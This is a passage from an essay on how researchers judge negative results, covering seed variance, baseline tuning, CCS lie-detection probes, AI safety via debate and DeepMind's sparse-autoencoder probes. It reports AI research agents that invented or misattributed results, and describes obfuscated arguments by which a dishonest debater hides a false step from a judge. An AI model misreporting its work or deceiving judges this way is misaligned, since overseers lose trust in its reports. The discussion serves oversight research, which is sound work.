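| Overfit a tiny dataset | The model can't memorise 20 examples: look for a bug in training | It memorises them: training works |
| Plant an answer | The method misses an obvious signal: check what it is reading | It finds the signal: weaken the signal and repeat |
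| Measure a ceiling | Even a "cheating" version does badly: change the data or the model | The ceiling is high: there is something to find |
| Read the raw data and outputs | Labels, inputs or scores are wrong: repair them and start again | The score measures what the team intended |
| Vary the seed | Some runs succeed: the method is unstable, and needs better settings | All runs fail: bad luck is unlikely |
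| Tune the method and baseline equally | The gap closes: the first comparison was unfair | The method still loses: it is probably at fault on this task |

A failure to reproduce a known result may not be the team's fault. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) mentions a researcher who tried to reimplement 255 machine-learning papers from their text alone and succeeded with 63.5% of them. The pair with the lie-detecting probe should therefore choose a result whose original code is available. They should also compare intermediate steps, since the final score can match even when the procedure was different. According to *Software Engineering for AI-Driven Science* (2026), coding agents can produce plausible numbers without following the intended procedure.

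Overfitting a tiny dataset means training on perhaps 20 examples until the model gets them all right. A linear probe has thousands of weights, so it can almost always fit 20 examples, even with random labels. If it can't, something is broken, but a successful fit doesn't show whether the probe detects lies. In reinforcement learning, a very simple task can serve as the same kind of check. OpenAI's *Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher* recommends debugging on tasks where a run ideally takes less than five minutes.

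The pair can make their own positive control by planting an answer in the data. For example, they could add the word "banana" to the end of every lie and "shed" to the end of every honest answer. If the probe still scores 50%, they may be reading the activations at the wrong word. If it scores close to 100%, they can weaken the pattern by putting "banana" on only 60% of the lies and 40% of the honest answers, so that anyone judging by that word alone would be right 60% of the time. A probe that finds this weaker pattern would probably also have found a similarly strong trace of dishonesty, so a null result on the real data is evidence against a trace of that strength.

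To estimate the ceiling, the pair could train a probe on the same kinds of lies they test it on. If it gets 95% right while their original probe, trained on other kinds, gets 60%, the activations contain the information and the difficulty is generalizing from one kind of lie to another. If both get 60%, no amount of training data from other kinds of lies is likely to make a linear probe on that layer work well.

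Reading the raw data exposes faults that an average hides. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated swimmer that could score about 130 points by curling up and flailing. The learning curve suggested successful training, but videos showed that the swimmer wasn't swimming properly. If the score had been low, videos might have shown that the scoring was broken.

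### Good and bad luck with seeds

Henderson and colleagues also ran a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, TRPO, ten times on HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated animal learns to run, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a significance test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

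There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so an extreme split shows what can happen, not how often it does. Alex Irpan, whose essay Rahtz quotes, says that such a clear separation takes "careful selection" of seeds. But researchers who report only their best runs are making that kind of selection. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that Henderson and colleagues used five seeds or fewer, as did every paper they reviewed.

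Five seeds can be far too few. On another task, Henderson and colleagues ran two algorithms five times each and found that one scored 44% higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −81% to +112% and t = 1.03. The earlier formula for the number of test answers also gives the number of runs needed. If the true difference is as large as the measured one, v/δ² is 5/1.03² ≈ 4.7, so each algorithm needs about 37 runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

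A recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), warns that "a single lucky seed is not evidence." A single unlucky seed isn't evidence either. Late in his project, Rahtz found that settings he had thought were fine worked in only one run out of three on the simple task of moving a dot to the centre of a square. If each run has a one-in-three chance of success, three runs will all fail about 30% of the time ((2/3)³ ≈ 0.30). It takes eight runs to bring the chance that all of them fail below 5%.

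Other methods need fewer repeats. A standard linear probe trained to completion on the same labelled data gives nearly the same result whatever the seed. The pair with the lie detector would learn more from changing the training examples.

### Tuning the new method and the baseline equally

Henderson and colleagues found that settings could matter more than the choice of algorithm. On HalfCheetah, the PPO algorithm scored 2,201 with the default network and 2,971 with a different activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input). It scored −1,180 with a larger network and the default activation function.

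Suppose a team's new method scores 2,500 on this task. It beats PPO with the default network by about 300 points, and the team might write a paper about the improvement. But after one change to the baseline, PPO beats the new method by nearly 500 points.

The choice of implementation also affects results. Three published implementations of TRPO, run with the same settings, scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. A team that downloaded the worst one would have a baseline that even a weak method could beat. Henderson and colleagues advise checking that a baseline matches its originally reported performance before using it for comparison.

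Unequal tuning can also make a good method look bad. In the first weeks of a project, a new method with one hastily chosen group of settings often competes against a baseline that other people have been improving for years. Suppose that one in ten combinations of settings would make the new method work. The chance that n random combinations include at least one good one is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

One attempt has a 10% chance of finding a good combination, and a team needs 22 attempts to raise that chance to 90%. If a good combination succeeds with only one seed in three, as Rahtz's did, a team that tries each combination once needs about 68 attempts.

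The team should give the new method and the baseline the same number of tuning attempts and the same amount of compute, choose settings for both on the same validation data, and then compare the best version of each on fresh test data. If the baseline is already well tuned, the new method needs the larger share of the remaining effort.

Even a comparison that looks fair can be misleading if information about the test answers has leaked into the training data. *scicode-lint* (2026) cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that found errors of this kind affecting 329 papers in 17 fields. If the baseline benefits from a leak and the new method doesn't, the new method will seem worse however well the team tunes it.

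### When the principle is at fault

Some methods fail even when the code is right and the settings are good. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a well-documented example. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced CCS as a way to find out what a language model believes, even when it says something else, without labels showing which answers are true. This would be useful for questions that humans can't answer reliably.

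The method turns each question into a pair of statements. "Are cats mammals?" becomes one text ending in "Yes" and another ending in "No". A linear probe reads the model's activations on each text and gives a probability that it is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to minimise

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term stops the probe from assigning a probability of 50% to every statement. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy both conditions.

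| Method | Uses correct answers in training? | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | No | 62.8% |
| The same, calibrated | No | 67.2% |
| CCS | No | 71.2% |
| Linear probe with labels (ceiling) | Yes | 83.7% |

Calibration here means adjusting the model's answers so that half of them are "Yes". This simple improvement to the baseline cut CCS's advantage from 8.4 points to 4.0. The results were still promising. When the researchers first showed one model a series of wrong answers, the model's accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

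Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, then proved that the loss doesn't single out truth. Take any yes/no feature of the questions, such as whether a question contains the letter k. Let the probe answer p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the feature is present, and the reverse when it is absent. For a question with the feature, the loss is

[1 − (1 − 0)]² + [min(1, 0)]² = 0

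It is also zero for a question without the feature, so a probe that detects the letter k does as well as a perfect truth detector.

Their second theorem covers probes that are less than certain, and it uses a corrected version of the loss that treats high and low probabilities symmetrically. If you take any probe and replace p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ on any set of questions, its answers to those questions flip but its loss stays the same. You can therefore turn any probe into one that gives any pattern of answers with the same loss.

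The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that a linear probe could represent them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They ended each film review prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS dropped to chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of the 50 seeds produced a probe that identified the added word perfectly.

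In a more realistic experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. When the researchers only implied her opinion, by describing how she always answered questions about companies wrongly, almost half of the CCS probes still predicted her answers to those questions. Two other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answers to them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes might not track Alice's beliefs. When the prompt stated her opinion, the probes could just be detecting whether the same word appears twice.

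Several of the checks described above make this negative result convincing. A probe trained with correct answers worked well in all the experiments, so the activations contained the information. The researchers tested three models and used a random probe as a floor. They also compared CCS with taking the first principal component, which ignores logical consistency. The two methods agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracy would. An earlier analysis of the original data by Emmons had found this simpler method about 97–98% as effective as CCS, so most of the remaining gain came from the paired statements rather than the new loss.

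Researchers could have kept tuning CCS indefinitely. A lower loss wouldn't have made a probe more truthful, because a probe for the wrong feature can reach the same minimum. A team should suspect the principle behind its method when training fully meets the objective and the result is still wrong. This sign isn't conclusive, since the accuracy of Rahtz's reward predictor also looked fine. An argument like the first theorem is needed to settle whether the principle is at fault.

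Other researchers changed the method and kept the direction. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups the examples by their most prominent features and normalises each group separately, which is meant to remove distractions like "Banana". *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) looks for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. Its method did no better than guessing on a test designed to be impossible, in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun.

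*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of these methods, along with methods meant to generalise from easy training questions to hard ones. None worked reliably when another feature was more prominent than truth. On a set of political statements, most methods picked up political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. Combining several probes only partly helped. The problem Farquhar and colleagues identified is therefore still open, but their proof only rules out relying on the CCS objective alone, not every attempt to find a model's beliefs without labels.

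### When AI agents run the experiments

AI agents now write and run many experiments, and some of them reject ideas on very little evidence. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the expected data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage and access to rented processors. The original researchers then reviewed the results.

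The agents did all the engineering, including debugging processors that kept crashing, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents discarded those hypotheses after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data.

The agent working on tables rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, an average of a little over two hours each. It still had more than 100 hours to design a stronger test, but it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original researchers, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent had made much the same objection in its final self-review.

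The agent studying personas did run one of the checks described above, though late. It gave a competing method the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned its paper's main claim.

These are only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The agents also had to submit something, which may have pushed them towards negative results. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent also ran experiments that were too small. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found the same weakness in a larger sample, judging the experiments too limited in 25.6% of papers by Claude Code, 41.0% by Codex and 82.1% by Kimi Code.

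Agents' code and reports need checking too. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent invented or misrepresented results, although the main agent caught all of them. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) distinguishes invented numbers from real ones that an agent attributes to the wrong experiment. A misattributed number is harder to spot because it appears somewhere in the logs. If an agent reports the baseline's score as the new method's, a team could abandon the method without having measured it.

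Such faults are hard to detect from a finished paper alone. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an audit by Luo and colleagues of papers from two automated research systems. Auditors who saw only the manuscript identified hidden faults with 53.7% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. With the code and logs as well, accuracy rose to 81.5%. A researcher who asks an agent to test an idea should therefore read the logs before accepting that the idea failed.

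Tests with known answers help agents find their own mistakes. *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026) describes building scientific software with an agent over 57 sessions, during which 15 faults came up. The agent fixed ten without help by comparing its output with a trusted reference program. One of the harder faults lasted 33 sessions, until a physicist worked out the cause.

A second agent can also serve as a reviewer. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) found that AI reviewers caught errors that human reviewers hadn't raised, such as data loaded in reverse order. The code ran without an error message but computed the wrong quantity.

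### How much checking a negative verdict needs

The amount of evidence should depend on how much the team wants to rule out.

| Verdict | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| This implementation failed | One run |
| This method doesn't work on this task | All seven checks, or a good reason for skipping one |
| This direction is wrong | An argument that covers every method in it, or several different methods that fail for the same reason after passing the checks |

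The agent working on tables drew a conclusion about a whole research direction from weak evidence about six methods. A team that only wants to free up its time can stop with less evidence than the table requires, as long as it doesn't claim to have shown that the method can't work.

It can also weigh the cost of each further check. Another round of checks is worthwhile while

r × G ≥ c

where r is the chance that the round uncovers a fault hiding a working method, G is how much better that method would be than the best alternative, and c is the cost of the round.

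Suppose the pair with the lie detector start with a 30% chance that their probe can work. They think a working probe would get a bad first result 50% of the time because of bugs or poor settings, while one that can't work would always get a bad result. After a bad result, the chance that the probe can work is 0.15/(0.15 + 0.70), or 18%. A working probe is worth 100 points minus 5 for computing, and the alternative project is worth 20, so G is 75. The alternative takes 26 weeks, so each week of checking means giving up about 0.8 points.

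| Week of checks | Share of remaining faults it would find | Chance the probe can work, before the checks | r | r × G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 18% | 14% | 10.6 points |
| Second | 50% | 4% | 2% | 1.5 points |
| Third | 25% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.4 points |

The pair should spend two weeks checking and drop the probe if they find nothing. The figures are guesses, and they slightly overstate the value of checking because they assume a repaired probe would certainly succeed. But the first week is worth more than ten times what the pair lose by spending it, so they should do it even if their estimates are badly off. If a working probe would be only 10 points better than the alternative, one week of checking would be enough.

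## Telling slow progress from a dead end

A team that has ruled out bugs and weak tuning can trust its negative results, but it still has to decide whether another method in the same direction would do better. The direction is a dead end if no method in it can reach the goal, and progress is just slow if some method can. After a run of failures, the two cases look much alike.

Discouragement is poor evidence of a dead end. Steinhardt thinks that feeling an idea won't work, or losing motivation after a few failures, doesn't rule it out. Such feelings rarely justify a large change in its estimated chance of success. But he thinks they are a good reason to try to show that the approach can't work, and when he can't show this, he often ends up more optimistic.

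### Counting failures

Each attempt tests only a tiny share of the possible ways to implement an approach. How strongly several failures count as evidence against the approach therefore depends on how likely each attempt was to succeed and how much the attempts had in common.

Suppose a direction has a 50% chance of being sound. If it is sound, each variant works 20% of the time, and if it isn't, none ever will. After n independent failures, the chance that the direction is sound is

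0.5 × 0.8ⁿ / (0.5 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.5)

| Independent failures | Chance the direction is sound, if variants of a sound one work 20% of the time | The same, if they work 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 44% | 49% |
| 2 | 39% | 47% |
| 5 | 25% | 44% |
| 10 | 10% | 37% |

If a research direction starts with a 50% chance of being sound, and each variant of a sound direction has a 20% chance of working, five independent failures lower the chance that the direction is sound to about 25%. The chance that a sixth variant works falls from 10% to 5%. If the five variants overlap so much that they count as only two, these chances fall only to 39% and 8%. If only one implementation in a thousand works even when the direction is sound, five failures barely lower the chance that it is sound.

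The pair with the lie-detecting probe could easily overcount, because five probes that read different layers but learn from the same conversations will probably fail together.

### Looking for a shared cause

The team can learn more by asking why the attempts failed than by counting them. Steinhardt lost months to attempts that were all failing for the same reason.

Suppose all five probes were trained on lies that researchers told a model to tell, and all five failed on models trained to lie. The probes' training examples might be the cause. Better examples would fix that, so the five failures count as roughly one, and the estimate goes back up to 44%. Or training the models to lie might have made them believe the false statements. A model that believes what it says isn't lying, so no lie detector can flag its answers, however well it reads the activations. If the goal was to catch such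 answers, the pair can stop without trying a sixth probe.

An argument that every variant of an approach will fail is the strongest evidence of a dead end, but it applies only where its assumptions hold. For example, an argument that assumes models report what they know doesn't apply to models that know the truth and hide it. The team should list the assumptions and look for a variant that breaks one of them. Failing to think of one is weaker evidence than a proof that none exists.

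### Goal measures, milestones and outsiders

Without such an argument, a team can check whether its gains show up in a measure tied to the goal. If three successive versions of the probe each have a lower training loss than the last, but their lead over the judge model stays at one point, the pair are improving something that doesn't matter. This is fairly strong evidence of a dead end if the measure is precise enough to have detected an improvement. It is weak evidence early on, when a method may need several working parts before it can help.

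Milestones are useful if the team forecast when it would reach them. Suppose it gave each of four independent milestones a 70% chance of arriving on time, and only one did. If the forecasts were good, one or fewer would arrive on time about 8% of the time (0.3⁴ + 4 × 0.7 × 0.3³ ≈ 0.08), so the team probably misunderstands either the problem or its own speed. Lateness alone is weak evidence, since Rahtz needed eight months instead of three and still succeeded. It is more worrying if the estimated time remaining doesn't shrink, for example if a team expects to need three more months in January and still expects to need three more in April.

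The team can also show an informed outsider the results, but not how long they took, and ask whether the outsider would start the project today. A "no" is a good reason to consider leaving the project but weak evidence that the direction is a dead end, because the outsider may prefer another project or be following the field's current fashions. The outsider's reason is more useful than the answer itself, since the team can often test it.

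### Debate and the obfuscated-arguments problem

AI safety via debate shows how hard it can be to judge a research direction even when researchers understand the obstacle well. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two models argue before a human judge. One breaks its claim into subclaims, the other picks a subclaim to dispute as false, and the first breaks that down in turn. If each claim splits in two, 20 rounds can reach one step out of about a million, and the judge checks only that step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the full argument in human terms may be too long to write out even when the model's own reasoning is short.

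In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They fixed several problems by changing the rules. For example, debaters exploited ambiguous wording, so the new rules let an opponent question a copy of the debater that didn't know how the debate had continued. But they had no fix for obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither can find the false step.

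Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number that a quick test shows isn't prime. Alice claims that it is prime because it has no factors below some number X and none above it. One of those two claims about factors must be false, but Bob would have to find a factor to know which, and that is far beyond any known method. They didn't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the judge might learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring.

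Their general recipe is harder to spot. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true and argues:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, F is true.

Exactly one of these two statements is false. If A is true, the second is false. If A is false, the first is false and the second is true, because logicians count an "if" statement as true when its first half is false. Alice can split both statements again in the same way, and after ten rounds she has 1,024 steps, one of them false. If Bob can only guess, he has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

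The judge can't reject every long argument that a single error would invalidate, because honest arguments often look the same. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying.

This greatly reduced what they hoped debate could do. In theory, debate could settle any problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They had extended this result to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. Both results assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. They now expected realistic debaters to reach only MA, roughly the problems whose whole proof a debater can write out for the judge to check. They turned to ways of trusting what a model has learned from data without verifying each answer by debate.

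Other researchers kept working on debate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) gave protocols in which an honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computing, but the debaters have to write out the full argument. Experiments with language models also found some signs that debate helps judges. Irving later said these experiments lacked the statistical power to detect obfuscated arguments, so their good results weren't evidence that the obstacle was gone.

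### The prover-estimator protocol

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each is true instead of finding the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues on that subclaim, and the judge checks the last one. In each round, Alice gains points if she names the direction of Bob's error correctly and loses points if she doesn't, in proportion to the size of the error.

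Suppose Alice's false claim rests on ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that the main claim is false and that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true. In a one-round debate, Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. If it is true, she wins 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points, and if it is false, she loses 0.9. Her average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

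Alice does no better by saying that 90% is too high. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that against any dishonest Alice, a Bob with somewhat more computing power can find probabilities that she can't reliably tell from the truth.

But Bob can give the same answer when all ten subclaims are true, and honest Alice then wins only 0.1 points for exposing him. With six such levels, the argument has a million final steps, and Bob's probability for each is off by only a millionth. A reward that small would be undetectable in training.

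The protocol therefore works for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find it effective, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies were positive, one error among the 50 would overturn it, so ρ would be 50.

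Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim correctly. If she has no stable argument, the protocol rejects even a true claim, which makes it safe but less useful. The guarantee holds on average over many questions. The bound on Bob's computation also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

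*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improved on this for the same class of problems. In its protocol, Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too fragile or draws a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from her argument. In the drug example, he catches a lie at least a quarter of the time at each level, so over three levels he catches it in at least one of every 4³ = 64 debates on average. A full search with 99 studies at each level would take 970,299 steps. The guarantee now holds for each individual question.

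They also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can obtain verdicts but assumes nothing about how they relate to one another. Researchers who want debate to handle more fragile arguments therefore have to stop treating human judgement this way.

### Reopening a parked direction

Barnes and Christiano made the obstacle unusually easy to return to by describing it precisely, publishing examples, and noting that debate might still work for robust arguments, which are wrong only if they contain many flaws. Five years later, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a theorem for that exception. A team that sets aside a direction should record what blocked it, which cases a solution would have to handle, and what change would justify returning to it.

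Those cases also help researchers judge a claimed solution. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the protocol to alignment researchers, and Barnes replied that she was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it solved the examples in her original post. She had always seen the problem as telling honest but fragile arguments from obfuscated ones, and the new protocol rejects both. Brown-Cohen and Irving agree that they haven't shown whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. The protocol therefore avoids the obstacle for questions that do have stable arguments, but the original problem remains open.

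The first version of the main theorem also contained an error, because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Chen, Li and Xun, now co-authors, found and corrected the error. A team that had committed years of work to the first version would have relied on a faulty proof.

Solving one obstacle may still leave a research direction with poor prospects. Suppose debate needs a protocol that resists obfuscation, stable arguments for the questions that matter, and training that makes models follow the protocol. If the chances of meeting these conditions are 20%, 40% and 50%, each assuming the earlier ones hold, the direction has a 4% chance of succeeding. A sound theorem might raise the first figure to 90% and the total to 18%, which could easily justify a small project. But even a perfect protocol would raise the total only to 20%, so the team should next test one of the other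 two conditions.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to test the training on small language models, which acted as prover and estimator on reading-comprehension questions. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover hardly changed, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, but they say their results don't refute the protocol and cover only a "narrow slice" of possible designs. They never tested obfuscated arguments. This result should hardly lower the 50%, because a prover that barely changes in training is evidence that one implementation failed.

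The UK AI Security Institute has already reopened this line of research. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) announced that the institute's alignment team would greatly expand research on debate, and listed a solution to obfuscated arguments among the parts still needed.

Pfau has since suggested a way to find out how often stable arguments exist that takes fairly little effort. Two debaters who can see a textbook's proof argue over whether it uses a particular theorem, before a judge who can't see the proof. A dishonest debater can offer a different, correct proof, so the honest one has to argue from what makes a proof natural. Barnes wants experiments like this to use well-trained judges and to test whether debate gets the right answer very reliably. She argues that showing a small but statistically significant lead over a baseline requires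 so many examples that each one has to be quick and shallow.

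## Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind: a research direction scaled back

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team spent much of 2024 studying sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It scaled the work back in March 2025 after a run of disappointing experiments, both its own and other people's. The team had not found a specific obstacle like the one that made Barnes and Christiano lose confidence in debate.

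### What the team hoped for and what it measured

An SAE rebuilds a model's activations from a long list of mostly inactive entries, which researchers call latents. The team's main design in 2024 was trained to minimise

loss = reconstruction error + λ × number of active latents

where the reconstruction error is the gap between the original and rebuilt activations, and λ sets how heavily each active latent counts.

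The team hoped SAEs would turn any activation into something people could read, which would make much of interpretability easier. In July 2024 it released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Google DeepMind (2024) hoped other researchers would use these SAEs to work on problems such as hallucinations and jailbreaks.

The team compared SAE designs mostly by their reconstruction error for a given number of active latents. An SAE can score better on this measure without having found the concepts the model uses. Suppose a model represents four features (red, blue, triangle and square), and every input has one colour and one shape. An SAE that found those four features would need two active latents per input. Another SAE could instead learn the four combinations, such as "red triangle", and would score better because it could rebuild every input equally well with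 only one active latent.

Nobody has a list of the true features in a real language model to check an SAE against. The Google DeepMind team also couldn't say how useful a lower error was, because it didn't know how low the error had to be for any particular use. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 Anthropic paper, drew many researchers to SAEs. Google DeepMind's later account says that in the first six months after the paper, the team learned little about whether SAEs could make activations readable.

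### A test on harmful requests

In a March 2025 forum post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described how the team finally tested SAEs on a practical task. They reasoned that SAEs should already make some otherwise hard task possible if they were going to help with ambitious goals later. They wanted a task that other people cared about, that might suit SAEs, and on which they could measure performance objectively.

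The Google DeepMind team chose the task of detecting harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training data. An ordinary linear probe, which they called dense because it uses all the activations, can pick up any accidental pattern that separates the training examples. The team expected a probe limited to a few sparse autoencoder latents to rely on the harmful intent itself, and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

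| | Training | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of prompts | HarmBench (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench, a benchmark of prompts that models wrongly refuse, and internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks added to harmful prompts | Three role-play prompts and a computer-generated suffix | Two other jailbreak prompts |
| Requests that make harmful text harmless | Count its words; ignore it as one item in a list | Repeat it in capitals; find synonyms |
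| Examples | 4,046, plus 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

A jailbroken request counted as harmful even if the model complied with it. A request to count the words in a dangerous instruction counted as harmless, so a probe couldn't succeed just by spotting alarming words.

The dense probe on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used the best single latent couldn't fit the training set. A probe with about 20 latents could fit the training set and handle similar prompts, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

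Smith and colleagues also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. It did about 0.002 worse than a probe on the original activations when the prompts resembled the training data, but 0.048 worse on the unfamiliar prompts. The SAE had evidently discarded information that mattered mainly outside the training distribution. The team couldn't have learned this from the average reconstruction error.

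### Whether the implementation was to blame

The near-perfect dense probe showed that the activations contained the information, so the problem had to be in the SAEs or in how the probes used them. The team suspected the SAEs' training data. It had trained the Gemma Scope SAEs for chat models on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without any replies written by the model, so the SAEs might have lacked latents for things that happen only in conversations.

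The team trained new SAEs from scratch on chat data and separately fine-tuned the existing ones on it. Both methods helped about equally. The original implementation had been weak, as suspected, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. The reconstructed activations improved less, with the loss on unfamiliar prompts falling only from 0.048 to 0.039.

The team also tried starting the fine-tuning from different points, resetting some of the latents so that they could learn new concepts, and even adding the probe's own training prompts to the SAE's data. None of these changes made a clear difference. When several reasonable fixes all reach about the same performance, another adjustment is unlikely to close the gap. But the team acknowledged that its experiments might have been too noisy to show small differences.

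The test was also slightly unfair to SAEs, because the team had used them to improve the data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. Otherwise the dense probe might have learned them and done worse on unfamiliar prompts.

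Even after the repairs, Smith and colleagues could think of several reasons for the result:

- Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE wouldn't isolate it.
- It might be a simple combination whose concepts the SAE had learned badly.
- The SAE might lack some of the necessary concepts altogether.
- The SAE might represent accidental patterns as clearly as real ones, so that a sparse probe had no reason to prefer the real ones.

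They guessed that a mixture of these problems was responsible. Better training could fix the second and third, but the first would be a more basic limitation. They had become unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a dense probe at this task. They called the result disheartening, but not enough by itself to justify a pivot.

### The same failure on other tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes much more broadly. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes/no question such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a text was written by a person. They compared SAE probes with five standard methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, and tried ten settings for each method. They ran most of the tests on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

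For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and then measured it on test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the choices to measure what a researcher would gain from having SAEs available, and called this the "quiver of arrows" approach. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance.

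The researchers had expected this, since a good dataset leaves little room for improvement. They hoped SAEs would help under harder conditions:

| Condition | What they changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
| Unbalanced data | 5% to 95% of examples in one class | No average improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels flipped | No average improvement over logistic regression |
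| Unfamiliar data | 8 datasets with changes such as translation | Logistic regression did better |

Latents can fail on unfamiliar data. One latent had learned the English phrase "living room" rather than the concept. It detected the phrase in English text with an AUROC of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test into French.

Their comparison with earlier work shows how much the results for SAE probes depended on the baseline. A group at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, SAE probes beat baselines that used only the last token (the last word or piece of a word) on 19.6% of datasets, compared with 2.2% when the SAE probes also used only the last token. After they added a baseline that could use the whole prompt, the SAE probes won on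 8.7% of datasets.

Some other researchers have reported better results for SAE classifiers. According to the critical survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), the choice of baseline clearly matters but may not explain every disagreement, because the studies also used different models, data and classifiers.

Two other projects influenced the team. Farrell, Lau and Conmy had tried to make a model unlearn knowledge about bioweapons by fixing the values of related latents, but this worked less well than existing methods. Wu, Arora and colleagues had found in *AxBench* that simple baselines beat SAEs at steering. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also reported that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

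### How the team weighed the evidence

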